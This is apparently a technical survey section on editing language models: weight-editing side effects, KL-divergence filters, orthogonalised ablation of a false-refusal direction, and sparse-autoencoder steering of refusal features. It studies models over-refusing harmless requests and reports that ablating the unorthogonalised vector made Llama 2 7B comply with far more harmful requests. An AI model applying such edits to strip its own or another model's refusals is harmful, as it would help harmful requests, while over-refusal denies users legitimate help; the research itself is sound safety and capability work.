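$$\boldsymbol{\Delta} = \frac{(\mathbf{v}_1 - \mathbf{W}\mathbf{k}_1)\,\mathbf{k}_1^{\top}}{\mathbf{k}_1\cdot\mathbf{k}_1}.$$

For any other key $\mathbf{k}$, the output then changes by

$$\boldsymbol{\Delta}\mathbf{k} = (\mathbf{v}_1 - \mathbf{W}\mathbf{k}_1)\,\frac{\mathbf{k}_1\cdot\mathbf{k}}{\mathbf{k}_1\cdot\mathbf{k}_1}.$$

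As with ablation, the side effect is proportional to an overlap, in this case between the edited key and the other key. A single edit may change unrelated outputs very little, but these small changes can add up over thousands of edits.

Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, showed that editing could seriously damage the general abilities of the models of the time. They applied four editing methods to GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2, then tested the models on eight tasks, including arithmetic, summarisation and question answering. Scores fluctuated and tended to fall as the number of edits grew. With one method, a single edit to less than 1% of the weights reduced Llama 1's scores to nearly zero on every task. Changing more facts at once usually did more damage.

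Gu and colleagues blamed excessive changes to the weights, which made the models fit the new facts at the expense of everything else. Their remedy kept only the entries of $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ that were largest relative to the original weights and set the rest to zero. This greatly reduced the damage and kept over 94% of the editing performance. But when Liu, Liu and Li (2026) tested the method on three models in *BetaEdit*, none of the new facts survived 5,000 edits.

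### Confining edits to unused directions

The side effect of ablation, $-(\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{r})(\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{x})$, is zero if the other ability doesn't read along $\mathbf{r}$ or if its inputs have no component along $\mathbf{r}$. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) applies the second condition to weight edits by confining each change to directions that protected inputs don't use. For example, if the third coordinate of every protected input is zero, a change that responds only to that coordinate leaves their outputs unchanged.

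Let $\mathbf{K}_0$ be a matrix whose columns are the protected keys. The directions perpendicular to all of these keys form what AlphaEdit calls the null space. A projection matrix $\mathbf{P}$ removes every part of an edit that lies outside it, so that $\mathbf{P}\mathbf{K}_0 = 0$ and

$$(\mathbf{W} + \boldsymbol{\Delta}\mathbf{P})\,\mathbf{K}_0 = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{K}_0.$$

The outputs for protected keys then stay exactly the same, however large $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ is. Fang and colleagues estimated $\mathbf{K}_0$ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, as earlier work had done. They report that Llama 3 8B kept its original scores on six language tasks after 3,000 edits, while older methods brought the scores close to zero after 2,000.

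This guarantee requires directions that the protected keys don't use at all, but Liu and colleagues point out that the keys together typically use every direction at least slightly. AlphaEdit therefore treats a direction as unused if its measured use falls below a threshold, so each edit slightly changes the outputs it should protect. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that the protection is also approximate because researchers estimate the null space from a limited sample of keys.

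Liu and colleagues measured this leakage in Llama 3 8B. It grew over the course of 2,000 edits and was often greater than with MEMIT, an older method without the projection. They also made 5,000 edits, one at a time, from CounterFact, a standard set of deliberately false facts. After editing with AlphaEdit, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3 8B could not produce any of the new facts, while after editing with MEMIT they produced 85% and 87% of them. With AlphaEdit, the older GPT-J produced 96%, so the collapse depends on the model.

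The same researchers proposed a repair that penalises changes to protected outputs and extends the protection to facts edited earlier. After 10,000 edits, Llama 3 scored 57 out of 100 on MMLU with the full repair, and 10 when they omitted either part.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed that general capability was largely stable up to 3,000 edits, but found that it declined from about 5,000. By 10,000 edits, Llama 3 8B's MMLU score had fallen from about 0.6 to about 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1). Its XSTest score also fell sharply after about 5,000 edits. None of the edits was about refusal, so editing facts can evidently damage refusal behaviour, just as editing refusal behaviour can damage factual knowledge.

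Some of Suresh and Hariharan's results need caution. At 5,000 edits, all four models they tested preferred the new fact to the old one in about half of cases, no better than guessing, yet GPT-J was back at 98% after 10,000. Models rarely recover from such damage after more edits, and GPT-J's score at 5,000 edits contradicts the 96% that Liu and colleagues measured at the same point. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is an artefact. The evidence that AlphaEdit eventually fails on Llama 3 is stronger, because both studies found it.

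Even where AlphaEdit works, its projection may not be the reason. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, found that in Llama 3 8B, at the default setting, the projection removes only a few dozen directions and leaves nearly all of the edit unchanged. When they switched it off, the model learned the new facts as well as before and retained unrelated facts about equally well. AlphaEdit also penalises large weight changes, and varying the strength of this penalty had a much greater effect. Lowering the threshold made the projection remove more directions, which protected unrelated facts better but caused the edits to fail more often. The removed directions evidently carried information that the edits also needed.

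The damage also depends on which inputs the edit is set to protect. *Moir* (2026) tested AlphaEdit with protected keys from Wikipedia text and with keys from another source. In Qwen3, the Wikipedia keys reduced scores on GSM8K (arithmetic problems) and HumanEval (programming) to near zero, while the other keys kept them near their original level. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 remained stable with either source, so a sample that works for one model may not be adequate for another.

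Removing false refusals usually takes a single edit, so it should avoid the damage that builds up over thousands of successive edits to facts. That edit can still be large, since ablation at every layer alters far more matrices than Liu and colleagues changed when they edited five layers of Llama 3. The work on facts suggests limiting the size of the change and testing it on samples of everything the model should keep doing, such as mathematics, code and the refusal of harmful requests, because a test on encyclopedia text alone could miss the damage.

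### KL divergence as a filter

Editors can use KL divergence to reject harmful edits before running any capability test. If $p(t)$ is the probability of token $t$ before the edit and $q(t)$ its probability afterwards, the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}.$$

The divergence is zero if the probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. To use it as a filter, the editor computes it for each candidate vector on ordinary requests, rejects candidates above a limit, and chooses the most effective of the rest. The test excludes falsely refused requests because the edit is supposed to change the model's predictions on those.

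Wang and colleagues' limit of 0.2 on the divergence at the first token of an answer is fairly loose. Suppose the model chooses between two opening words and gives one a probability of 80%. With natural logarithms, an edit that lowers this to 50% has a divergence of 0.19, which is within the limit, while lowering it to 40% gives 0.33, which is over it.

For small weight changes, there is a simple link between divergence and the size of an edit. Yang and colleagues use the approximation

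$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} F_{ij}\,\Delta_{ij}^2,$$

where $\Delta_{ij}$ is the change to one weight and $F_{ij}$ estimates how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight. Doubling every change quadruples the divergence, which is another reason to make an edit no stronger than necessary. Two edits of the same size can also differ greatly in cost if one changes more sensitive weights.

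Wang and colleagues say their filter kept MMLU scores steady when they varied how much of the true-refusal direction they removed from the false-refusal vector. This is plausible, but MMLU scores are easy to preserve with such a filter, because the filter and the usual scoring method are both based on the model's prediction immediately after the prompt. The scoring method compares the probabilities of the answer letters as the next token.

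A measure of the first token can't detect errors that appear later in an answer. For a whole answer of $N$ tokens, the divergence is the sum of the divergences at each position:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\text{answer}} = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid y_{<n})\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid y_{<n})\big)\right],$$

where $y_{<n}$ stands for the tokens before position $n$ and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over answers written by the original model. Imagine an edit that gives each token a 1% chance of being wrong where the original model would certainly have been right. The divergence at the first token is only 0.01, far below the limit of 0.2. Over 300 tokens the total is about 3, and about 95% of answers would contain at least one error.

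After 2,000 edits, Suresh and Hariharan's models matched the scores that Fang and colleagues had published for the probability of the right answer, but they wrote incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan could not establish whether the editing or a fault in the published code caused this.

Averaging over requests can also hide damage. If an edit leaves 99 requests unchanged and ruins the hundredth, with a divergence of 5, the average divergence is 0.05 and the edit passes. An editor can catch more of these failures by measuring the divergence at every token of long answers, separately for mathematics, code and other kinds of text, and by checking the worst cases as well as the average. The editor must still read some of the answers, because replacing "Sure" with "Certainly" can produce a larger divergence than a small shift in probability that changes one digit of a result.

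## Removing the direction specific to false refusals

An editor who wants to keep true refusals has to avoid ablating the part of the false-refusal direction that overlaps with the direction for true refusals. Wang, Hu and colleagues first subtract that part, a step called orthogonalisation, and ablate only what remains. They tested the method on five open chat models from 2023 and 2024, including the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

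### From two vectors to one edit

The method starts with three sets of requests: harmful, pseudo-harmful and ordinary harmless ones. The difference in means between the harmful and harmless sets gives a vector $\mathbf{v}$ for true refusals, and the difference between the pseudo-harmful and harmless sets gives a vector $\mathbf{w}$ for false refusals. The researchers screen the candidates for both vectors with their KL divergence filter.

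To reduce the overlap between the two vectors, the researchers scale $\mathbf{v}$ to length one and compute

$$\mathbf{w}' = \mathbf{w} - \lambda\,\mathbf{v}\,(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{w}).$$

The number $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{w}$ is how far $\mathbf{w}$ extends along $\mathbf{v}$, and $\lambda$ sets how much of that to subtract. Setting $\lambda = 0$ leaves $\mathbf{w}$ unchanged, and $\lambda = 1$ makes it perpendicular to $\mathbf{v}$. Values in between give partial orthogonalisation, a name some later papers also use for the whole method.

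For example, let $\mathbf{v} = (1, 0)$ and $\mathbf{w} = (0.6, 0.8)$, so that $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{w} = 0.6$. Setting $\lambda = 1$ removes the whole 0.6 and gives $\mathbf{w}' = (0, 0.8)$. Setting $\lambda = 0.5$ removes half and gives $\mathbf{w}' = (0.3, 0.8)$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.35 with $\mathbf{v}$, down from 0.6.

The last step is to scale $\mathbf{w}'$ to length one and ablate it from the model's activations at every layer and token. An example shows the effect on refusals. A harmful request has the activation $(10, 0)$, entirely along the true-refusal direction, and a pseudo-harmful request has the activation $(6, 8)$, entirely along the original $\mathbf{w}$. The table gives the component of each activation along $\mathbf{v}$.

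| Edit | Harmful request | Pseudo-harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 |
| Ablation with $\lambda = 0$ | 6.4 | 0 |
| Ablation with $\lambda = 0.5$ | 8.8 | 2.6 |
| Ablation with $\lambda = 1$ | 10 | 6 |

Without orthogonalisation, the harmful request loses more than a third of its component along $\mathbf{v}$, and the model may start to answer it. With full orthogonalisation, the harmful request loses nothing, while the pseudo-harmful request keeps its component of 6 along $\mathbf{v}$ and loses its entire component of 8 along the other axis. The edit works if that second component was needed to trigger the refusal. If 6 along $\mathbf{v}$ is enough by itself, the model will still refuse.

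Ablation is guaranteed to leave the component along $\mathbf{v}$ unchanged only within a single activation. Perpendicular directions can still interact in later layers, so anyone making the edit has to measure whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

### What happens without orthogonalisation

Llama 2 7B originally complied with 2.3% of harmful requests (3 of 128). This rose to 46.1% (59 requests) when Wang and colleagues ablated the unmodified false-refusal vector, and to 3.1% (4 requests) when they ablated the orthogonalised vector instead.

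Removing the orthogonalised vector still prevented many false refusals, raising compliance on the hard subset of OR-Bench from 14.8% to 65.6%. The model continued to refuse about a third of these requests. In terms of the example, some of them may lie far enough along $\mathbf{v}$ to trigger a refusal even without the other component. Other refusals may depend on a different direction, if false refusals vary by task as Maskey and colleagues suggest.

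Orthogonalisation undid about 98% of the increase in harmful compliance, which is good evidence that the overlap with the true-refusal direction caused nearly all the damage to true refusals in this model. The same subtraction worked less well in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), which applied it to vectors for other behaviours. Those vectors had weakened models' resistance to adversarial prompts as a side effect. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the refusal component reduced that side effect by only about a quarter, so the refusal direction evidently contributed to it, but most of it had other causes.

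The two results are hard to compare directly. The newer study used vectors that were not meant to change refusals, and it measured safety with prompts designed to get around safety training, whereas Wang and colleagues used plain harmful requests. Still, a vector perpendicular to the refusal direction can clearly affect safety.

### The results across models

The main results cover all five models. For harmful requests in these results, the researchers identified refusals with WildGuard, a language model trained to judge whether an answer is a refusal. In the comparison of vectors with and without orthogonalisation, they searched the answers for stock refusal phrases instead, so the figures for the same model differ. Llama 2 7B's compliance with harmful requests rose from 1.6% to 5.4% by WildGuard's count and from 2.3% to 3.1% by the phrase search.

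A search for stock phrases misses refusals in unusual wording, and it counts an answer as a refusal if the model apologises and then helps. A judging model can handle such cases but sometimes misreads an answer. For harmful requests, WildGuard's figures are probably the better guide, since what matters there is whether the model helped.

An increase from 1.6% to 5.4% of 128 harmful requests is roughly an increase from two requests to seven. With so few requests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 5.5% before the edit and from about 3% to 11% after it. Because these ranges overlap, the experiment can't show whether the edit weakened true refusals at all, and it can't rule out that the model now answers several times as many harmful requests as before. To find out, a developer would have to test the model on a thousand or more harmful requests.

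The hard harmless questions from XSTest have the same problem, since there are only 66 of them. Each question changes the compliance rate by 1.5 percentage points, and a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. This is precise enough to detect a large reduction in false refusals, but not to rank two methods with similar rates.

For general capability, the researchers used MMLU and ARC-C, a multiple-choice test of school science. They state that every change was smaller than 1.0 point, but their own table includes a loss of 1.1 points on ARC-C. The discrepancy hardly matters in practice. The full ARC-C test has 1,172 questions, so 1.1 points is about 13 questions, which could easily be chance. (In an overview of earlier work, Goyal and Daumé list this method as untested for general capability, which overlooks these scores.)

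The small losses across five models are the strongest evidence for the method. However, both tests are multiple-choice, so they would miss errors that appear only in longer answers.

### Using λ to set how cautious the model is

The editor can choose how cautious the model should be by setting $\lambda$. At a higher $\lambda$ the edited model keeps more of its caution, and at a lower $\lambda$ it answers more readily. In the request about cutting off the head of a fish, someone preparing dinner wants instructions, while an operator running an educational service for young children might prefer a warning. Changing $\lambda$ requires no new data or further training, because the vectors $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{w}$ stay the same.

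Lowering $\lambda$ has a cost, because the ablated vector then includes more of the true-refusal direction. If $c$ is the cosine similarity between $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{w}$, and both have length one, an activation that lies entirely along $\mathbf{v}$ loses this fraction of its component along $\mathbf{v}$:

$$\frac{(1-\lambda)^2c^2}{1 - c^2 + (1-\lambda)^2c^2}.$$

Because of the square in the numerator, small reductions of $\lambda$ below 1 remove very little of the harmful request's component along $\mathbf{v}$. In the example, where $c = 0.6$, lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.9 removes only about 0.6% of that component, but about 10% of the pseudo-harmful request's. The losses are 12% and 56% at $\lambda = 0.5$, and 36% and 100% at $\lambda = 0$. An editor who wants fewer false refusals than full orthogonalisation gives might therefore do well to start with values just below 1.

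Real harmful requests, unlike this one, usually produce activations with some component along $\mathbf{w}'$ as well, so those activations lose more than the formula predicts.

Wang and colleagues found that safety declines faster in some models than in others as $\lambda$ falls. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that the overlap between the two vectors differs between models. At $\lambda = 0.5$, a model with an overlap of 0.3 would lose about 2% of the true-refusal component, while a model with an overlap of 0.8 would lose about 31%. Another likely reason is that some models refuse harmful requests by a wider margin than others. If the component along $\mathbf{v}$ drops from 10 to 6.4, a model that refuses whenever it exceeds 5 would still refuse, but one with a threshold of 8 wouldn't.

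No single value of $\lambda$ is therefore safe for every model. The editor has to measure compliance with harmful and pseudo-harmful requests at several values and choose one based on the results. Ideally, the editor would then test that value on requests not used to choose it, because the best of several noisy measurements tends to overstate the true result.

Adjusting $\lambda$ also differs from weakening the edit. Removing only half of the unmodified vector $\mathbf{w}$ would reduce the edit's effect on true and false refusals in the same proportion. Orthogonalisation changes the direction of the edit, so it can protect true refusals and still remove all of the component specific to false ones.

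### Ablation compared with addition

Wang and colleagues also found that adding the true-refusal vector, which makes a model refuse more, lowered its scores on MMLU and ARC-C, while ablation left them nearly unchanged.

A likely reason is that addition shifts every activation, while ablation barely changes those that contain little of the direction. But the comparison isn't a controlled test of the two operations, because one edit makes the model more likely to refuse and the other makes it less likely. A model that refuses more often may get a multiple-choice question wrong because it starts to decline, even though its knowledge is intact. A fairer test would use addition and ablation to reduce false refusals by the same amount, then compare the scores.

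### Ablation compared with SCANS

*SCANS* (Cao, Yang and Zhao, 2024) comes closer to such a test because it also aims to reduce false refusals. It adds a refusal vector to the activations when a request seems harmful and subtracts it when the request seems harmless. Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama 2 7B, and each did better on one of two measures. The figures in the last row of the table below come from the two papers' separate tests on the hard subset of OR-Bench.

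| Measure for Llama 2 7B | SCANS | Ablation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU score | 40.5 | 47.2 |
| Harmless XSTest questions answered | 91.8% | 85.2% |
| Hard OR-Bench requests answered, before and after the edit | 8.9% to 39.8% | 14.8% to 65.6% |

SCANS answered more of the harmless questions in XSTest, but its MMLU score was almost seven points lower. Cao and colleagues measured an XSTest rate of 90.8% themselves, a point below the rate in the comparison. Their results also confirm the damage. The unedited model scored 47.2 on MMLU, and SCANS raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.76 to 9.32.

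A likely cause is that SCANS changes so much. In 7-billion-parameter models, it adds or subtracts a vector at each of layers 10 to 20, so the shifts can accumulate. It does this for every request, including MMLU questions.

Llama 2 7B is also the model whose MMLU score SCANS lowered the most. Cao and colleagues measured a drop of only 0.6 points, from 53.6 to 53.0, on the 13-billion-parameter version. Vicuna, another family of open chat models, lost 3.1 points at 7 billion parameters and 0.8 at 13 billion. The seven-point gap therefore shouldn't be taken as typical of SCANS.

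The choice of test also affects which method looks better at removing false refusals. SCANS looks strong on OKTest, where it reduced the refusal rate of Llama 2 7B from 53.7% to 0.3%, but Wang and colleagues left this test out of their comparison. Ablation looks better on the hard subset of OR-Bench, where it raised compliance by about 51 percentage points, compared with about 31 for SCANS. These two increases come from separate experiments with different starting rates, so the comparison is rough.

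Both methods carried some risk of weakening true refusals. SCANS reduced Llama 2 7B's refusal rate on the 200 harmful questions in XSTest from 100% to 93.5%, although the model still refused over 99% of the requests in two other sets of harmful requests. XSTest's harmful questions are a harder test because they closely resemble its harmless ones, so an edit that looks safe on openly harmful requests could still fail on them.

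Cao and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, as Wang and colleagues did in part of their work. Three people unconnected with the study judged the answers of two models on XSTest and OKTest, and the refusal rates they found were close to those from the phrase search. Cao and colleagues suggest that a phrase search is more reliable on steered models because they refuse in more uniform wording. Röttger and colleagues had found a gap of 11 points between a phrase search and human judgement for the unsteered Llama 2, so the method may be less accurate before an edit than after it, which would distort the measured change in refusal rate.

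Running SCANS adds little overhead. With it, Llama 2 7B produced 39.6 tokens per second instead of 40.6 and used about 1% more memory. Ablation adds no such overhead once the editor has written it into the weights.

### Newer models and the same idea in training

All five models in the original study are now at least two years old, and current models have gone through different safety training. Goyal and Daumé's study is the closest to a replication. They found that the method also reduced false refusals in Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B without significantly changing MMLU scores or refusals of plain harmful requests, although it weakened the models' resistance to adversarial prompts. These models also date from 2024, and none has more than 8 billion parameters. The method has not been tested on large models from 2026.

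Other researchers have since applied orthogonalisation to training. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) use gradients to investigate why a model learns to refuse harmless requests even when its training data contains correct, helpful answers to them. The gradient for a training example is a list of numbers that gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would most increase the model's error on that example. Training moves the weights the opposite way.

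In Llama 2 7B, the gradients for harmful requests were very similar to one another and lay mostly along a few directions, so they added up to a strong, consistent push towards refusal. Chen and colleagues also tested pseudo-harmful requests, which look harmful but are harmless. The gradients for these requests resembled the harmful requests' gradients more closely when the requests were paired with refusals than when they were paired with helpful answers. Learning to refuse harmful requests would then also teach the model to refuse pseudo-harmful ones.

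Their remedy closely resembles the calculation for $\mathbf{w}'$, but it works on gradients instead of activations. They find the main directions of the harmful gradients and build a projection matrix $\mathbf{P}$ that keeps only the part of a gradient along those directions. For each pseudo-harmful example with gradient $\mathbf{g}$, they train with

$$\tilde{\mathbf{g}} = \mathbf{g} - \mathbf{P}\mathbf{g},$$

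and leave the gradients for harmful and ordinary examples unchanged. The helpful answers then change the weights only in directions that the refusals of harmful requests use little.

The projection slows learning. For a small step, the error on an example falls in proportion to the squared length of the gradient used. If a gradient has a cosine of 0.6 to a single refusal direction, 36% of its squared length lies along that direction, so the projected step reduces the error only 64% as much as the full step would. The model would learn nothing from an example whose gradient lay entirely along the refusal directions. Chen and colleagues found that the gradients for pseudo-harmful requests were more spread out, so a useful part remains after projection.

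Their method, GOAL, also has a separate component that pushes the activations of harmful and pseudo-harmful requests apart. They report a relative improvement of up to 14% on false refusals over the next best method, and an improvement of up to 1.2% on safety. Because GOAL combines two components, these results don't show how much orthogonalisation contributes.

Chen and colleagues observed that in Llama 2 7B, harmful and pseudo-harmful requests formed distinguishable groups at layer 13 but overlapped increasingly in deeper layers. For ablation, this suggests that a vector specific to false refusals might be easier to find in the middle of the model than near its end. The evidence is a set of two-dimensional plots of activations with thousands of dimensions, so groups that overlap in the plots may still be separate in the full space. Measuring how well a simple classifier distinguishes the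 two kinds of request at each layer would be a more reliable test.

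## Adjusting single features found by a sparse autoencoder

Orthogonalisation removes the true-refusal direction from a difference-in-means vector, but the vector can still contain other things that pseudo-harmful requests share, such as violent vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder may be able to separate these parts by splitting each activation into components called features. An editor can then try to change only the feature linked to refusal.

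### How an autoencoder splits an activation

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on a language model's activations, usually at one layer. Its encoder turns an activation $\mathbf{x}$ into a much longer list of numbers $z_1, \dots, z_m$, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation from this list:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

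Here $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction the autoencoder learned for it, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant vector. Training brings $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ close to $\mathbf{x}$ while keeping the number of active features small, either by penalising each active feature or by keeping only the strongest few.

Suppose the autoencoder has the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and $\mathbf{b}$ is zero. It could rebuild the activation $(3, 4)$ from $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ with strengths 3 and 4, or from $(0.6, 0.8)$ alone with strength 5. Training favours the second option because it uses a single feature. Researchers hope that directions found this way match things the model represents separately, such as a topic or a tone. They interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it.

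Adjusting a single feature could allow a finer edit than ablating a difference-in-means vector. Suppose falsely refused requests differ from ordinary ones in only two features, with violent vocabulary stronger by 3 on average and refusal by 4. The difference-in-means vector is then $3\mathbf{d}_{\text{violence}} + 4\mathbf{d}_{\text{refusal}}$, and ablating it affects both features. With an autoencoder, the editor can lower the refusal feature and leave the violence feature at its original strength.

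The separation is never perfect, because an autoencoder has far more features than the activation has dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap.

### What clamping does

To clamp a feature is to replace its strength $z_i$ with a chosen value $c$. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, also add back whatever part of the activation the autoencoder failed to rebuild. The edited activation is then

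$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (c - z_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

Clamping therefore adds a vector whose size depends on the input. With $c = 10$, the activation moves 10 units along $\mathbf{d}_i$ if the feature is inactive, but only 3 units if the feature has a strength of 7.

Clamping a feature to a high value shifts the model's activations on almost every input, while clamping it to zero changes them only when the feature is active. Adding and ablating a vector differ in much the same way.

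### Amplifying a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

O'Brien and colleagues tested feature amplification as a way to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more unsafe requests, and measured its effect on the model's other abilities. Their autoencoder took as input the 3,072-number activations after the model's sixth layer and had 24,576 features, with 32 active at a time.

To find candidates, they recorded the model's refusal of one request for instructions to make a Molotov cocktail and collected the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of it. They clamped each feature in turn to 12 and ran the model on 250 requests from the WildGuard test set. For the main experiments, they chose the feature that most increased refusals of unsafe requests.

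| Measure for Phi-3 Mini | No edit | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard requests refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe WildGuard requests refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Harmless XSTest questions refused | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

These are large losses. Guessing on MMLU's four-option questions would give 25%, so at 12 the model had lost most of its measurable knowledge.

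Part of the damage comes from the choice of feature. Another candidate, also clamped to 12, left GSM8K at 76.9% and raised refusals of safe WildGuard requests only to 19.5%. It still lowered MMLU to 57.5%, and it was less effective: the model refused 79.1% of unsafe requests.

How strongly the features are clamped matters even more. When O'Brien and colleagues clamped both features to 4, the model's MMLU score fell by only three points and its GSM8K score didn't fall. Even this mild edit cut the success rate of one automated attack on the model's safety training from 54% to 13%.

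### What the controls rule out

Although the edited model refuses more often, O'Brien and colleagues checked its benchmark results and found no refusals, so its lower scores reflect wrong answers. On MMLU, the model chose option C far more often than any other. Its scores also fell in every category, including mathematics, where few questions could be mistaken for harmful ones.

The autoencoder's inaccuracy is not the cause either. When the researchers replaced the activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions but clamped no features, the model scored 66.5% on MMLU and 85.7% on GSM8K.

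The most informative control used a feature for Western philosophy. Amplifying it made Phi-3 Mini bring philosophy into unrelated answers. When asked for the email address of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles, the model described them as the creation of "the artist and philosopher Alan Turing". Benchmark scores fell, as they had with the refusal feature, and in some cases they fell further.

This makes it unlikely that the losses are specific to refusal features. O'Brien and colleagues suggest in their abstract that these features may be deeply entangled with general capability, but when they discuss the philosophy result, they acknowledge that it points to the method instead. A strong constant shift disturbs the model's processing of every input, whatever the feature represents. Both features came from the same layer of the same autoencoder, so the control doesn't show whether another layer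 or a better autoencoder would reduce the damage.

### The test on Llama

O'Brien and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with a new autoencoder. Clamping a refusal feature to 2.5 raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard requests from 59.8% to 80.0%. It also lowered the model's scores on MMLU from 68.0% to 59.1% and on GSM8K from 78.9% to 60.7%.

The 60.65% refusal rate reported for harmless XSTest questions is probably a copying error. The main results list the same figure as the GSM8K score, while the appendix lists the XSTest rate as 8.00%, unchanged from before the edit. If the appendix is right, the edit didn't increase false refusals on XSTest, although refusals of safe WildGuard requests rose from 3.1% to 11.9%.

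The appendix also shows that the damage can set in abruptly. At a clamp value of 1, the GSM8K score was slightly above its original level. At 3, it had fallen to 7.1%, while MMLU was still at 53.1%, so an editor who checked only MMLU would have underestimated the harm. GSM8K probably suffered more because errors add up over its longer answers.

### From amplifying to damping

All these results come from edits that make a model refuse more. Removing false refusals requires the opposite edit, so the losses don't carry over directly. Damping the refusal feature should do less harm if it is weak or absent on ordinary text.

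In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the feature's encoder value instead of clamping it. Multiplying by 100 left Phi-3 Mini's MMLU score almost unchanged at 67.7%, but multiplying by 500 reduced it to 1.8%. Since multiplying a value of zero would have had no effect, the feature must be at least slightly active on MMLU questions. If serious damage begins at a strength of about 12, as it did with clamping, the original value was typically between 0.02 and 0.12, so setting it to zero would change the activation very little.

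That is good for general capability, but damping the feature still might not remove false refusals. Multiplying the feature by 100 also raised refusals of harmless XSTest questions from 21.6% to 32.8%. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the feature is present on such questions but normally too weak to affect the answer. If so, something else causes the false refusals the model already makes, and damping this feature would leave many of them in place.

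A feature that is active during refusals does not necessarily cause them. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examined a model that sometimes declined a question and sometimes answered it wrongly. A feature associated with apologies was active in 97% of the refusals, yet amplifying it never produced an apology. Only one of the refusal features examined had a causal effect, and it acted through the refusal's opening word.

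Several features may also be able to cause the same refusal. O'Brien and colleagues found at least five in Phi-3 Mini that increased refusals when amplified, so the model might still refuse after an editor damps one. Damping them all might stop the model from refusing harmful requests, because the researchers found these features in its refusal of one. A narrow edit would need a feature that is active mainly in false refusals. Such features may exist, since Joad and colleagues found that each category of refusal has some features of its own.

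### A range of safe strengths

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested both strengthening and suppressing features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a much more capable model than Phi-3 Mini, using an autoencoder with millions of features. The researchers chose 29 features related to social bias and political views. For each, they multiplied the feature's direction by a factor from −20 to 20 and added the result to the model's activations, with negative factors suppressing the feature.

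For all 29 features, MMLU accuracy was highest when the feature's factor was between −5 and 5, and fell sharply outside that range. Results on a test of biomedical questions were similar. Edits within the range could still have large effects. For example, moving the factor for an anti-abortion feature from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. Moderately suppressing a feature can thus change behaviour without much measurable loss of knowledge.

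None of the 29 features concerned refusal. Unlike clamping a feature to zero, subtracting a fixed vector shifts the activations on every input. The factors can't be compared with O'Brien and colleagues' clamp values because the two studies scale them differently. The capability scores were somewhat noisy because the researchers estimated them from ten sampled answers per question, so small losses within the range could have gone unnoticed.

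Anthropic also found side effects that were unexpected given the features' labels. Over the same range, a feature for awareness of gender bias raised the age bias score by 13% and the gender bias score by 10%. The anti-abortion feature changed answers about immigration by 21.6%, while a feature for immigration changed them by 3.9%. Anyone who turns down a feature labelled "refusal" would need to test other behaviours, especially closely related ones such as giving safety warnings.

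### Zeroing features in a newer model

In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) set some features to zero and measured capability, but they aimed to increase refusals. For each request, their method zeroes the features that contribute most to the start of the model's own answer, on the assumption that the request is harmful. It also boosts a fixed set of refusal features. In Qwen3.5-4B-Base, the method reduced the share of harmful answers from 90.3% to 26.3% on a set of disguised harmful requests.

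The edit lowered MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 50.0% to 45.4% and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 40.0% to 35.1% when applied to every request. A gate that limited the edit to risky requests removed nearly all of the loss. When Ding and colleagues tested zeroing and boosting separately, the combined edit reduced capability more than either part alone. Zeroing features is likely to do harm when the model is using them. On a science question, the features that contribute most to the answer are probably ones the model needs. Damping a fixed refusal feature should be safer if that feature is inactive on such questions.

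Ding and colleagues also adapted O'Brien and colleagues' method to the same model. The edit lowered the MMLU-Pro score by only 2 points and did not lower the GPQA score. These results look much better than those for Phi-3 Mini, but 19% of the model's answers to the disguised harmful requests degenerated into unusable text, compared with 0.3% before the edit. *Mind the Coherence Gap* also reports significant coherence problems in text produced with a commercial tool for steering features.

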